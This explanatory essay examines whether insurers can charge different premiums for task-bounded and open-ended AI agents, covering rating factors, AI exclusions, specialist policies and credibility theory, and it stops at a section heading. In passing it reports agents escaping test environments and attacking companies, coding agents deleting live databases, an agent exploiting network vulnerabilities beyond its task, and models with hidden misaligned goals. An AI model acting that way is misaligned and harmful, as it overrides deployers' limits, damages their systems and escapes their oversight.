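# Can insurers price the risk difference between bounded and open-ended AI agents?

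## What would it mean to price bounded and open-ended agents differently?

Insurance is a promise to pay for certain losses if they happen during a set period, usually a year, in return for a fee called the premium. Insurers rarely charge every customer the same premium. A builder with steelworkers on high-rise sites pays more to insure against workplace injuries than an office of the same size, because steelworkers get hurt more often than office workers.

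The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools to act at its own discretion. Such an agent might issue refunds, answer email or change a company's code. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the agent, decides how much freedom it has. A task-bounded agent has a defined task, listed tools, limited permissions and a clear end point. An open-ended agent has a broad goal and chooses its own subtasks, tools and duration.

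If insurers charged less for task-bounded agents, deployers would have a financial reason to prefer them. Fire insurance already works this way. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Classification Statement of Principles* gives the example of a lower rate for buildings with sprinklers, which may lead owners to install them. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for tying AI developers' premiums to safety standards and certification.

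Insurers have little data on which to base a discount, though. They have seen few claims from agents, developers replace their models every few months, and nobody can read an agent's goals reliably. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li considers the pricing question unsettled because agents also leave a thin audit trail and do not always behave the same way twice. For now, most agent risk falls under silent coverage, meaning policies that neither name nor exclude AI losses, and insurers are beginning to write exclusions, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

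### What a premium consists of

In the textbook *Basic Ratemaking*, Werner and Modlin start from the rule that the price of any product equals its cost plus profit. Unlike most sellers, an insurer does not know the cost at the time of sale. The premium has to cover estimated future losses, claims-handling expenses, other expenses such as brokers' commissions, and a profit for the capital the insurer puts at risk.

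Insurers estimate losses from how often claims happen and how much they cost. In Werner and Modlin's example, 2,000,000 insured units produce 100,000 claims, a frequency of 5%. The claims cost $300 million in total, an average of $3,000 each. Multiplying 5% by $3,000 gives an average loss of $150 per unit. For a single policy, the expected loss is the probability of a claim during the policy period multiplied by the average cost of a claim.

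The "unit" in that calculation measures exposure, the amount of insured activity. Home insurance uses one house for one year, and US workers' compensation uses each $100 of payroll. For an agent, the unit could be a policy-year, a completed task or a dollar handled. The choice matters because an agent that processes ten times as many refunds has roughly ten times as many chances to get one wrong.

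Everything that the premium adds to expected loss is the loading: expenses, profit, an allowance for uncertainty and the cost of capital held against bad years. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write a premium for agents as

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

where E[L] is expected loss, θ is a margin on top of it, and CVaR₉₅ is the average loss across the worst 5% of cases. The insurer charges a fraction λ of that bad-case average.

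In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a retailer deploys two agents. The refund agent works through a queue of customer requests, can pay refunds only up to a cap on each payment, and stops when the queue is empty. It has a 1% yearly chance of causing a claim, and the average claim costs $100,000, so its expected loss is $1,000 a year. It could cause a claim of that size without breaking the cap by repeating the same mistake over 400 refunds of $250. The business agent's only instruction is to raise the retailer's profit, and it has access to email, payments and code. It has a 2% yearly chance of causing a claim, and the average claim costs $500,000, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year.

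Expected losses in this invented example differ tenfold, because frequency differs by a factor of two and severity by a factor of five. A real insurer does not know any of these probabilities or costs. It could easily calculate prices from them, but getting them is hard and may not be possible.

The loading can change the gap, though not always. Suppose, again with invented figures, that θ is 30% and λ is 5%, and that the formula is applied to a policy-year (Xu and colleagues apply it to single tasks). The refund agent's worst 5% of years average $20,000 in losses, so its premium is $1,300 plus $1,000, or $2,300. The business agent's worst 5% average $200,000, so its premium is $23,000. The ratio is still ten to one because, when fewer than one year in twenty has a claim, the worst 5% of years include every claim, and the bad-case term is just another multiple of expected loss. An insurer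 worried about rare disasters would need a stricter cut-off than 95%.

The insurer would probably also want a larger margin for the agent it understands less. If θ rose to 100% for the business agent alone, that premium would reach $30,000. The additional $7,000 would be a charge for the insurer's ignorance, since the agent's expected loss would be unchanged. A deployer would still take the $7,000 into account when choosing between the two agents, but a competing insurer with better information could charge less.

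### Why one price for both is unstable

A rating factor is a verifiable feature of the insured that changes the premium, such as the age of a house. Insurers use rating factors to group customers with similar expected costs and charge each group its average, because few customers have enough history of their own to base a price on. Grouping makes the average usable, but the American Academy of Actuaries points out that it doesn't make any individual member of a group more predictable.

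An insurer that ignores a real difference between groups can face adverse selection, in which high-risk customers buy, low-risk customers leave, and the flat price no longer covers the insurer's costs. Werner and Modlin give an example with 50,000 high-risk customers who cost $230 each and 50,000 low-risk customers who cost $130 each. Two insurers start with equal shares of both groups. One charges everyone $180, while the other charges each group its own cost. Every year, one customer in ten compares prices and goes to the cheaper insurer. In the first year, the flat-rate insurer gains high-risk customers, loses low-risk ones, and loses $250,000. It raises its price to $185, and more low-risk customers leave. By the fifth year it charges $197.20, has more than twice as many high-risk customers as low-risk ones, and still loses money. The cycle ends when the insurer starts to price the groups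 separately, fails, or sells only to high-risk customers at $230.

If an insurer charged a flat price and covered equal numbers of each agent in the invented pair, the price would have to cover an average expected loss of $5,500. A deployer with only a refund agent would pay $4,500 more than its expected loss, and a deployer with only a business agent would pay $4,500 less. The first deployer might switch to an insurer that recognises the difference, or go without cover. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, when life insurance societies in the early 1900s ignored known differences in mortality by age, younger members left for cheaper competitors or dropped their insurance, and prices rose for the older members who stayed.

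Adverse selection depends on customers noticing the price. Where agent losses fall under silent coverage, the agent has no separate price, so the deployer of a refund agent cannot tell that it is subsidising anyone. Adverse selection is therefore a reason to expect different prices once insurers sell explicit cover for agents, but it puts much less pressure on insurers before then.

### Autonomy levels, and a test for lasting changes

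The obvious candidate for a rating factor is autonomy. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, sorts AI systems into five levels:

1. Assistive systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, produce text or software and have no authority to act beyond the conversation.
2. Tool-enabled copilots retrieve information and prepare actions, but a person approves the material decisions.
3. Autonomous digital agents carry out transactions, change files or contact outsiders themselves.
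4. Multi-agent systems divide a larger goal among several agents, which delegate work to one another.
5. Cyber-physical agents act on the physical world through robots, vehicles or industrial controls.

Alongside the levels, Zhu tests whether a system makes persistent changes to anything outside itself. The wording comes from a NIST notice seeking advice on security, which asked for comments only on agents capable of such changes and excluded ordinary chatbots. Zhu applies the test to underwriting, the insurer's assessment of whether and how to cover a risk, because a system that passes it can cause an insured loss directly. A chatbot that gives bad information may still lead to a claim, but a person usually has to act on the information first. A model that scores job applicants also fails the test unless it starts, authorises or controls what happens next.

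Zhu calls autonomy a "first-order rating variable", arguing that it affects both how often claims occur and how large they are. That seems likely, but the argument is based on how these systems work, without claims data to support it.

The levels are also too coarse to separate bounded from open-ended agents. The refund agent and the business agent both pay out money without a person's approval, so both make lasting changes and belong on level three. An insurer that rated by level alone would charge them the same. Zhu's more detailed list of rating variables separates them. It covers the authority to start payments, communicate with outsiders, modify live software, decide consequential matters, handle sensitive data and control physical processes. The refund agent can make payments up to a cap and decide small claims for money, while the business agent can pay, write to anyone and alter code.

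Neither the levels nor the list captures how broad the agent's goal is. Weil and colleagues give that more weight. They distinguish an agent from a mere tool by the extent to which it acts directly in the world towards long-range goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to reach them.

### Four senses of "bounded"

People use "bounded" for at least four different limits, and an outsider can check some of them much better than others.

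Limited permissions restrict what the agent can do. NIST mentions least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its job requires, among the security practices that organisations already draw on for agents. An inspector can read the account settings, or attempt a payment above the cap and see whether the payment system refuses it. The cap is reliable only if the payment system enforces it, because the model may not follow an instruction that forbids refunds over $250.

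A defined task restricts what the deployer asks for. An inspector can easily read the instruction, but checking that the agent kept to it requires the trace, the logged sequence of the agent's tool calls and messages. A narrow task can also come with wide permissions. For example, a refund agent that runs on an administrator's account can delete the order database. Xu and colleagues combine these limits in what they call a defined role, which fixes the type of task, bounds permissions and yields comparable records. They argue that an unrestricted general-purpose agent does not produce comparable exposures. Combining the limits is practical for an insurer, but it hides which of them reduces losses.

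A limit on time or budget caps how long the agent runs, how many steps it takes or how much it spends, and is easy to verify with timers and bills. Such a limit helps against errors that accumulate. If the refund agent in the hypothetical example had stopped for review after 100 payments, its mistake would have cost $25,000 instead of $100,000. The limit helps much less against a single destructive act. Xu and colleagues cite incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted live databases with one tool call.

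The remaining sense concerns whether the model itself pursues anything beyond its assigned task. Weil and colleagues distinguish misalignment, where a system can do the job but has goals that conflict with the user's, from lack of capability and from deliberate misuse. NIST likewise lists the pursuit of misaligned objectives as a risk of models that no attacker has tampered with. No outsider can currently verify that a model's objective is limited, and a short instruction doesn't prove that it is. How far tight permissions contain a model with hidden goals is a separate question.

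| Limit | Refund agent (invented) | Business agent (invented) | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Refunds up to a cap | Email, payments, code | Account settings; test payments |
| Task | Clear the queue | Raise profit | The written instruction; conduct only through traces |
| Time or budget | Stops when the queue is empty | None | Timers, step counts, bills |
| Objective inside the model | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing reliable |

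A task-bounded agent is bounded in the first three rows of the table. Its name promises nothing about the fourth.

### Five tests for a usable price difference

Actuaries judge rating factors by many criteria, and five matter most for agents. The feature must predict losses and last through the policy period, the insurer must be able to verify it and estimate its effect closely enough, and competition must not remove the price difference. Werner and Modlin add social and legal criteria, such as affordability and privacy, though their examples come mostly from household insurance.

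Insurers cannot base prices on features they cannot verify, even when those features plainly affect risk. Werner and Modlin observe that a surgeon's skill must affect malpractice claims but is hard to measure objectively, so insurers use substitutes such as board certification and years of experience. The American Academy of Actuaries lists "moral character" among the traits that insurers cannot readily determine. A model's inner objective is similarly hard to determine. The agent's permissions are the natural substitute, as long as the insurer checks the settings in use and does not rely on an application form, where a deployer has an incentive to list fewer tools than the agent has.

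A feature that an insurer can verify may still be a poor predictor of losses. The Academy considers a plausible connection to losses sufficient, without proof of cause and effect, as with a house in a river valley and flood claims. The connection between wide permissions and large claims is at least that plausible. The case for the breadth of the task is weaker, because the two invented agents, like many real deployments, differ in both permissions and task. A third agent, told to raise profit but given only the refund agent's permissions, would help separate the two effects. If its losses resembled the refund agent's, an insurer should charge for permissions and ignore the goal. Predictive value also requires that members of a class resemble one another, and "open-ended agents" may be too mixed a group for its average loss to predict the losses of any one agent well.

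The smaller the difference in risk between two agents, the more accurate the insurer's estimates must be to tell them apart, so a twofold difference would need far better data than a tenfold one. Suppose the estimates for the two invented agents could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The refund agent's expected loss would lie between about $330 and $3,000, and the business agent's between about $3,300 and $30,000, so the insurer could still say which agent should have the higher premium. At a factor of four, the ranges would overlap and the insurer could no longer be sure.

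Actuaries use "credibility" to mean the weight, from 0 to 1, that they give to observed claims relative to a prior estimate. For a new kind of risk, it starts near 0. Insurers can still price by judgement, which the Academy accepts is sometimes the only method available, for instance when they insure people in new occupations. Nuclear insurance is an encouraging precedent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds evidence that insurers put considerable effort into pricing each reactor site, although loss data remain scarce. But nuclear policies cap payouts, which protects insurers from the worst losses, and reactors, unlike AI agents, are not redesigned every few months.

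Agents differ most from houses and reactors in how long their features last. The Academy wants a rating feature to stay constant for the length of the contract, but a deployer can widen an agent's permissions in an afternoon. Insurance may encourage this through moral hazard, because insured parties tend to take more risk when somebody else will pay. Zhu drafts two model clauses to address the problem. One is a scope condition, which limits cover to stated tasks, tools or permissions. The other requires the deployer to report any material change that expands the agent's autonomy, connects it to new systems or removes an approval step. Zhu sensibly warns against drafting the scope condition so narrowly that an ordinary model update voids the cover. This leaves a gap, because after an update the refund agent has the same cap and queue but runs on a different model, so the cap and queue may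 affect losses differently.

Competition would normally encourage insurers to price differences in risk. The first motorcycle insurers to charge young riders more could charge older riders less, and Werner and Modlin describe how they drew profitable adult customers away from their competitors. For agents, competition could also discourage separate prices. Checking permissions costs money, and in the invented example an inspection that cost more than $4,500 would cancel out the refund agent's deployer's gain from leaving the flat price. It may also take some time for claims to reveal that an insurer is charging too little. An insurer that covered 20 business agents at the refund agent's premium of $2,300 would collect $46,000 a year against expected losses of $200,000. If claims were independent, it would still have about a two-in-three chance of having no claims in the first year, and during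 that year a competitor charging $23,000 would find it hard to justify its price to customers.

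## Do insurers charge by an agent's scope today?

An insurer can respond to an agent's scope by asking about it, refusing to cover some uses, or charging a different premium. By late 2026, many insurers were refusing some AI risks, and researchers had proposed detailed questions about scope. Evidence that scope changes a premium is much harder to find. Sellers of specialist AI policies link their prices to the system's quality or safety, but those terms are broad, and the link doesn't establish that the hypothetical refund agent would cost less to insure because its task is narrow.

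### Policies that do not mention AI

Silent coverage for agents comes mainly from three kinds of ordinary business policy. Cyber insurance covers hacking and data breaches, professional liability covers clients' losses from faulty services, and general liability mainly covers injuries and property damage. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers typically use a company's size or revenue as a rough measure of how much AI activity they cover.

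Under a policy priced that way, an agent's scope has almost no effect on the premium. If the retailer replaced its refund agent with the business agent, its expected loss would rise from $1,000 to $10,000 a year (both figures are invented), but its premium would probably stay the same because its revenue would not change.

Underwriters may also be too relaxed about agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The questions and respondents differed, so the gap is only a rough sign of a problem.

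### Exclusions in liability policies

Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly in their policies, mostly by excluding it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wordings for US insurers, filed optional generative AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026, including forms CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 for general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms so far, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (2026) cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in general liability filings across 49 states by mid-2026.

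A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, so the count doesn't measure how many policies contain one. The Bloomberg Law article describes the rollout so far as limited, though trade journalists make it sound more extensive. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers in August as preparing to exclude AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), believes that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. She has a commercial interest in the problem because her new company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI.

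The ISO exclusions don't distinguish between AI systems by scope. They define generative AI as any machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. A chatbot that drafts slogans, the refund agent and the business agent all meet that definition. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sensibly objects that this groups systems that wait for the next instruction with agents that plan and act over long periods.

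The same exclusion can still affect the two invented agents differently. General liability doesn't normally cover purely financial losses, so the refund agent's 400 mistaken payments would fall outside the policy with or without an AI exclusion. The business agent could defame a competitor by email, which general liability policies often cover, but an AI exclusion could remove that cover. The wording also matters. Bloomberg Law contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss with exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output, which may apply even when AI played only an incidental part.

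Some exclusions are broader still. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* mentions "absolute" AI exclusions in some professional liability policies and some directors and officers policies. In October, Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, had warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach. Insurers could, for example, exclude only agents that have no spending limit, which would give deployers a reason to set one.

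### Cyber policies

Cyber insurers have been slower to exclude agents. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026) describes reviews of policy wording by MSIG, QBE, Beazley and other insurers. The reviews came after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked companies, without causing reported damage. The insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applied to AI. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

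Most cyber policies assume a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one of them on its own, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No conventional hacker is involved, and the agent may have had permission to be in the network at the start. Some insurers may conclude that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

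This probably leaves a larger gap for open-ended agents. An agent with wide permissions can do a lot of damage with the access its deployer gave it, while an agent with narrow permissions would often have to get around a control first, which looks more like a security event. The refund agent is an exception, because it could make all 400 of its mistaken payments without getting around a control.

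Some insurers have added AI cover to cyber policies, but not always for the losses that agents cause. Zhu's survey of products reports that AXA XL's addition covers data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act. Those risks mainly concern companies that develop their own models, so a retailer that deploys another company's model would get little cover from it for either a bounded or an open-ended agent.

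### What specialist AI policies pay for

A few companies sell affirmative coverage, which names AI losses and states when the insurer pays for them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines liability cover with a safety standard and audits. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's policies would pay when an agent caused harm, for example by exposing customers' personal data or misquoting tax information, and that prices would reflect how safe the system was. A profile of AIUC in the startup newsletter Why You Should Join gives a maximum limit of $50 million and lists failures in an agent's use of tools among the insured events, but it is a weak source for policy terms because it encourages people to work for the company.

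Armilla AI sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's. Its product page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, describes cover for claims arising from an agent's incorrect decisions or its failure to refer a problem to a person. The limits are $25 million per customer in total and $5 million per model. An announcement by Armilla AI (2026) also mentions improper use of tools. The product page doesn't list what Armilla refuses to cover or what its underwriters ask about autonomy.

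The same page gives an example of a procurement agent whose policy specifies a measure of order accuracy. When the agent falls below the agreed level and places clients' orders with the wrong suppliers, the policy pays the clients' claims. The refund agent could have a similar measure, such as the share of requests it decides correctly. A measure for the business agent is much harder to find, because profit changes for many reasons and a good quarter would not show whether the agent had deceived a customer. Armilla does not state that every agent needs such a measure, but an insurer that insisted on one would find open-ended agents hard to cover.

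Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its aiSure product has versions for AI vendors that guarantee their models' performance, for businesses that want cover for their own losses, and for businesses worried about lawsuits. It can pay out when a model misses an agreed standard, without anyone having to prove legal liability. A Munich Re spokesman quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* gave a limit of up to $50 million. A partnership with Mosaic Insurance started with a capacity of 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

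Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains pricing more clearly than any of the other sellers' material. It states that the quality of the model and the stability of its performance determine the premium. Munich Re estimates the chance of future underperformance from the model's past results. That works well for fraud detection, where somebody eventually finds out which transactions were fraudulent. An agent that chooses its own subtasks may rarely repeat one often enough to build a comparable record. The FAQ describes any type of model as insurable and does not mention autonomy, but it is a guide for customers, so underwriters may well ask about autonomy once a customer applies.

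Cowbell plans to sell a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents, starting on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review, it will cover misdirected transactions, runaway usage charges, and losses from systems that exceed their authority or act without a required approval. Cover for exceeded authority or a missing approval depends on the deployer having set limits. If the refund agent paid out $300 against a cap of $250, it would clearly have exceeded its authority, but the limits on an agent told to raise profit are much less clear. The policy will also cover inaccurate and unsafe outputs, so the business agent's deployer would still have some protection.

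These policies also differ in whose losses they cover, which makes their prices hard to compare. Armilla's agent cover is for claims by third parties, but mistaken refunds are the retailer's own loss. Cowbell's cover for misdirected transactions may include such refunds, and Munich Re's cover for a business's own losses might include them if the agent missed an agreed standard. If a retailer received a lower quote for one agent than for the other, it would need to check that both quotes covered the same losses before attributing the difference to scope.

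### Refusing part of the risk

Some affirmative policies already restrict scope by covering only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. A deployer could easily declare the refund agent's purpose, but declaring the business agent's purpose as "raising profit" would either cover almost everything or be too vague for an insurer to accept. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. An insurer that applied this exclusion strictly could exclude both agents, since nobody can fully explain how their models reach a decision.

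An older Armilla product, the performance warranty described in One80's *AI Warranty Term Sheet* (2024), restricted the data instead. It excluded use of the model with data that was missing, inaccurate or misleading compared with the data Armilla had evaluated, and it paid no more than the model's annual cost. Armilla's current liability policy is a different product, but it similarly covers only what the insurer has examined.

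This kind of restriction can partly replace a price difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer covers equal numbers of the two agents at a flat price, and a declared-purpose clause removes 60% of the business agent's expected loss. The insurer's expected annual payout would fall from $10,000 to $4,000 for each business agent and stay at $1,000 for each refund agent. The flat price before loading would fall from $5,500 to $2,500. The refund agent's deployer would then pay $1,500 more than its expected loss, instead of $4,500 more.

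The business agent's deployer would bear the remaining $6,000 itself, so it would have a financial reason to prefer the refund agent even though the premiums were equal. This incentive works only if the deployer knows about the clause, and Kenneally told Hinton that most companies do not know they have lost AI cover. A higher premium is harder to overlook because the deployer sees it before anything goes wrong.

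### What underwriters could ask

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists detailed questions for insurers. Some concern autonomy, including whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out and how much human oversight it has. Others cover how open-ended the use case is and whether the agent deals with customers or works with other agents. The report also recommends looking at access settings, approval procedures and records of past incidents. The table applies some of these questions to the invented pair.

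| Question | Refund agent (invented) | Business agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it recommend actions or carry them out? | Carries them out | Carries them out |
| How much human oversight does it have? | No approval for each payment | No approval for each action |
| How open-ended is the use case? | One queue of refund requests | Any way of raising profit |
| What access does it have? | Refunds up to a cap | Email, payments, code |

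Only the last two questions separate the agents; the first two have the same problem as Zhu's autonomy levels. But there is no agreed scale for "how open-ended" an agent is, so two underwriters might answer that question differently for the same agent. According to the report, policyholders also often answer questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes by honest mistake.

The list is a proposal, and some of its authors have a commercial interest in it. Cristian Trout, the corresponding author, works for AIUC, as do three of the other 36 authors. AIUC sells insurance for agents and publishes a safety standard, and the report recommends that insurers reward companies for adopting robust standards. In the report's comparison of four standards, AIUC's is the only one that requires systems to meet performance benchmarks. Other authors work for the insurer QBE, the brokers Aon and Tysers, AI developers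 and universities. Authors other than Trout do not necessarily endorse every claim. These commercial interests don't make the questions bad, but the report is better evidence of what AIUC and its collaborators want insurers to ask than of what most insurers ask today.

Zhu, who works at New York University, similarly argues that insurers should make delegated authority a main rating factor instead of relying on revenue alone, because the same model carries a modest risk when it drafts text under supervision and a much larger one inside a payment system. That is a convincing reason to ask about an agent's permissions, but it doesn't establish how much to charge for them.

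Asking customers about their agents may not be enough. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether they have the controls they claim. Hinton reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is even roughly right, an insurer that asked only the usual cyber insurance questions, such as those about passwords and backups, would learn little about the risk from an agent.

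### From questions to prices

Trout and colleagues' report also includes a schematic pricing formula. It starts from expected loss and applies factors for the system's specifications, its sector and accumulation risk (the risk that one cause produces many claims at once), then allows for profit. Scope would enter through the specifications factor, as a discount or a surcharge.

An insurer would have to avoid counting scope twice. If it had tested the business agent and correctly estimated its expected loss at $10,000, that estimate would already reflect the agent's wide permissions, and doubling it for open-endedness would overcharge the deployer. If the insurer knew only the invented average of $5,500 across the two agents, it would need a factor of about 0.18 for the refund agent and 1.8 for the business agent. The formula doesn't supply those factors, and choosing them is the hard part.

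*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites precedents from nuclear and cyber insurance. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A 40% discount on $5,500 would leave the refund agent's deployer paying $3,300, still more than three times its expected loss. But insurers give those discounts for better safeguards among broadly similar customers. If bounded and open-ended agents belong in separate classes, as builders and offices do, the difference in premiums could be much larger.

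Specialist insurers describe in general terms what affects their prices. Armilla's product page cites a technical review of each system, and Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* describes underwriting based on measured performance, controls and governance. Klaimee, a startup that insures agents, claims to set prices from public data, 30 questions about governance and more than 100 tests of the agent's behaviour. "Controls" and "governance" may include permissions, but none of these statements gives a narrower task or tighter permissions as a reason for a lower premium. Neither Armilla's product page nor Munich Re's FAQ gives a rate or discount for either.

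The law firm Fenwick relays reports from market participants that some insurers have raised premiums or added scrutiny because of AI, while others have declined to cover it. Of these accounts, this one comes closest to showing a price effect, but it concerns AI-related exposure in general. A surcharge on any company using AI would raise the cost of both hypothetical agents and give the retailer no reason to choose the refund agent.

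### Why a price difference might not be public

State governments regulate most US insurance. An insurer licensed in a state, called an admitted insurer, generally has to set rates that are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A difference between two customers' rates is unfairly discriminatory if it does not reflect a difference in their expected costs. Depending on the state and the type of insurance, the insurer may need approval before using a rate, or may only need to file it and be ready to defend it. Many states relax these rules for large commercial customers. An admitted insurer that included a discount for task-bounded agents in its filed rates would therefore need to justify it, although it could rely partly on judgement where claims are scarce.

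Surplus lines insurers specialise in unusual risks that admitted insurers will not take. They generally do not have to file their rates with state regulators or justify them, so an underwriter could charge more for the business agent on judgement alone. Armilla AI offers its cover only through licensed surplus lines brokers.

Exclusions are easier to see than price differences. Anyone with access to state filings can count the exclusions that admitted insurers have submitted, but a discount in a surplus lines quote may be known only to the insurer, the broker and the customer. The lack of a discount on a seller's website is therefore weak evidence that no underwriter gives one. Two quotes from the same insurer for the same company and cover, differing only in the agent's scope, would be much better evidence.

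## Can claims experience reveal the difference?

Insurers normally find out what a risk costs by covering it for several years and counting the claims. If they did this for both kinds of agent and the task-bounded ones had fewer or smaller claims, they could set the discount without agreeing on how to measure autonomy. The number of policies they would need depends on how rare claims are, how much the two kinds of agent differ, and how long a model stays in use.

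### Experience rating for one deployer and for a class

Experience rating means setting a premium from past claims. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the usual formula:

New estimate = Z × observed average + (1 − Z) × prior estimate

Z is the credibility of the observed claims, from 0 to 1. When an insurer rates a single deployer, the observed average comes from that deployer's own claims, and the prior estimate is the normal rate for its class. When it rates a class, the observed average comes from the claims of all deployers in the class, and the prior estimate may be the average across all classes or the class's current rate.

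Only class rating can support a general discount for task-bounded agents. But if insurers rated deployers individually, those whose agents caused more claims would pay more. This could produce part of the same price difference without anyone having to define "open-ended".

An insurer can learn very little from one deployer's claims record. In the invented pair, the refund agent has a 99% chance of a year without a claim and the business agent has a 98% chance, so a claim-free year barely helps the insurer tell them apart.

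Car insurance is a more encouraging case. Bailey and Simon used Canadian data to show that a single car's claims record for one year has measurable credibility, according to a summary by The Infinite Actuary, an actuarial exam-preparation company. They also found that the credibility of an individual record varies with how narrowly the insurer defines the class. If open-ended agents were a very mixed class, each deployer's own record would deserve more weight. But Bailey and Simon could measure such a small effect only because they had the records of a whole rating plan, and insurers have nothing comparable for agents.

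### How many claims are enough?

Actuaries have worked on this question since at least 1914. *Chapter 18 Credibility and Bonus-Malus* recounts how Mowbray asked that year how much payroll an insurer had to cover before its average loss became dependable. The classical answer is a "full credibility" standard, the number of claims at which an insurer can set Z to 1 and ignore its prior estimate.

A common version requires the observed number of claims to fall within 5% of the expected number at least 90% of the time. The derivation has four steps:

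1. Suppose that claims happen independently and at a steady average rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so an insurer that expects μ claims faces a standard deviation of √μ.
2. When μ is large, the distribution is close to a normal (bell-shaped) curve, in which 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean.
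3. To meet the standard, 1.645 × √μ must therefore be no more than 0.05 × μ.
4. Rearranging gives μ ≥ (1.645 / 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims.

At the refund agent's claim frequency of 1% a year, it would take about 108,000 policy-years to observe 1,082 claims. An insurer covering 1,000 such agents would need more than a century. Measuring exposure in completed tasks wouldn't help, because the standard depends on the number of claims, which doesn't change with the unit of exposure.

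Open Actuarial Textbooks leaves the choice of the 5% and the 90% to the actuary's judgement. An insurer willing to accept an error of 25% instead of 5% would need only 43 claims, or about 4,300 policy-years at the same frequency. The expected losses of the invented pair differ tenfold, so an estimate with that error would be accurate enough for a useful discount.

The standard can also require too few claims. If one fault in a shared model caused several claims, the variance of the claim count would be larger than its mean, and the required number of claims would rise in proportion. A variance of twice the mean would raise the requirement from 1,082 claims to about 2,165.

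### Using claims before there are enough of them

Under the classical method, an insurer with fewer than the 1,082 claims needed for full credibility can still give its claims data partial weight. That weight, Z, is the square root of the share of the 1,082 claims the insurer has. If 1,000 refund agents produced 10 claims in a year, Z would be √(10 / 1,082), or about 10%. The other 90% of the weight would go to the insurer's prior estimate.

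Another method, named after the actuary Hans Bühlmann, uses the weight

Z = n / (n + K)

where n is the number of observations, here policy-years. K is the average variance in a single risk's results divided by the variance between the true averages of different risks. The numerator measures luck, and the denominator measures real differences. If luck is large compared with the real differences, K is large and the claims get little weight.

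Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of agents with the invented frequencies of 1% and 2%, but can't tell which is which. Their average frequency is 1.5%, so with Poisson claims the average variance from luck is 0.015. Each true frequency is 0.005 from the average, so the variance between them is 0.005², or 0.000025. K is therefore 0.015 divided by 0.000025, or 600 policy-years.

A single agent observed for one year would then have a credibility of 1/601. A claim would raise the insurer's estimate of its yearly claim frequency from 1.5% to about 1.66%, while a year without claims would lower it only to about 1.4975%. A deployer with 600 agents of the same unknown type would have a credibility of 50% after a year. A class with 1,000 policy-years would have a credibility of about 63%, compared with 10% under the classical method.

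The gap arises because the classical method sets an accuracy target without considering how much the risks differ. *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (Mahler, 1986) offers a rule of thumb for converting between the methods, in which the full-credibility standard is roughly eight times K when both are measured in claims. At an average frequency of 1.5%, a K of 600 policy-years equals 9 claims, so the matching standard would be about 72 claims. By the same rule, the usual standard of 1,082 claims would suit risks whose true frequencies typically differ from the average by only about 9%. That standard is far too strict for two classes when one has claims twice as often as the other.

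However, to calculate K, the insurer must already know how much agents differ, which is what it is trying to find out. If the true frequencies were 1.4% and 1.6%, K would be 15,000 policy-years instead of 600. Actuaries sometimes choose K by judgement, and for agents they would probably have to. Bühlmann's method lets an insurer start adjusting prices early, but those prices would depend heavily on its guess about K.

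### Ranking two classes takes less data than pricing them

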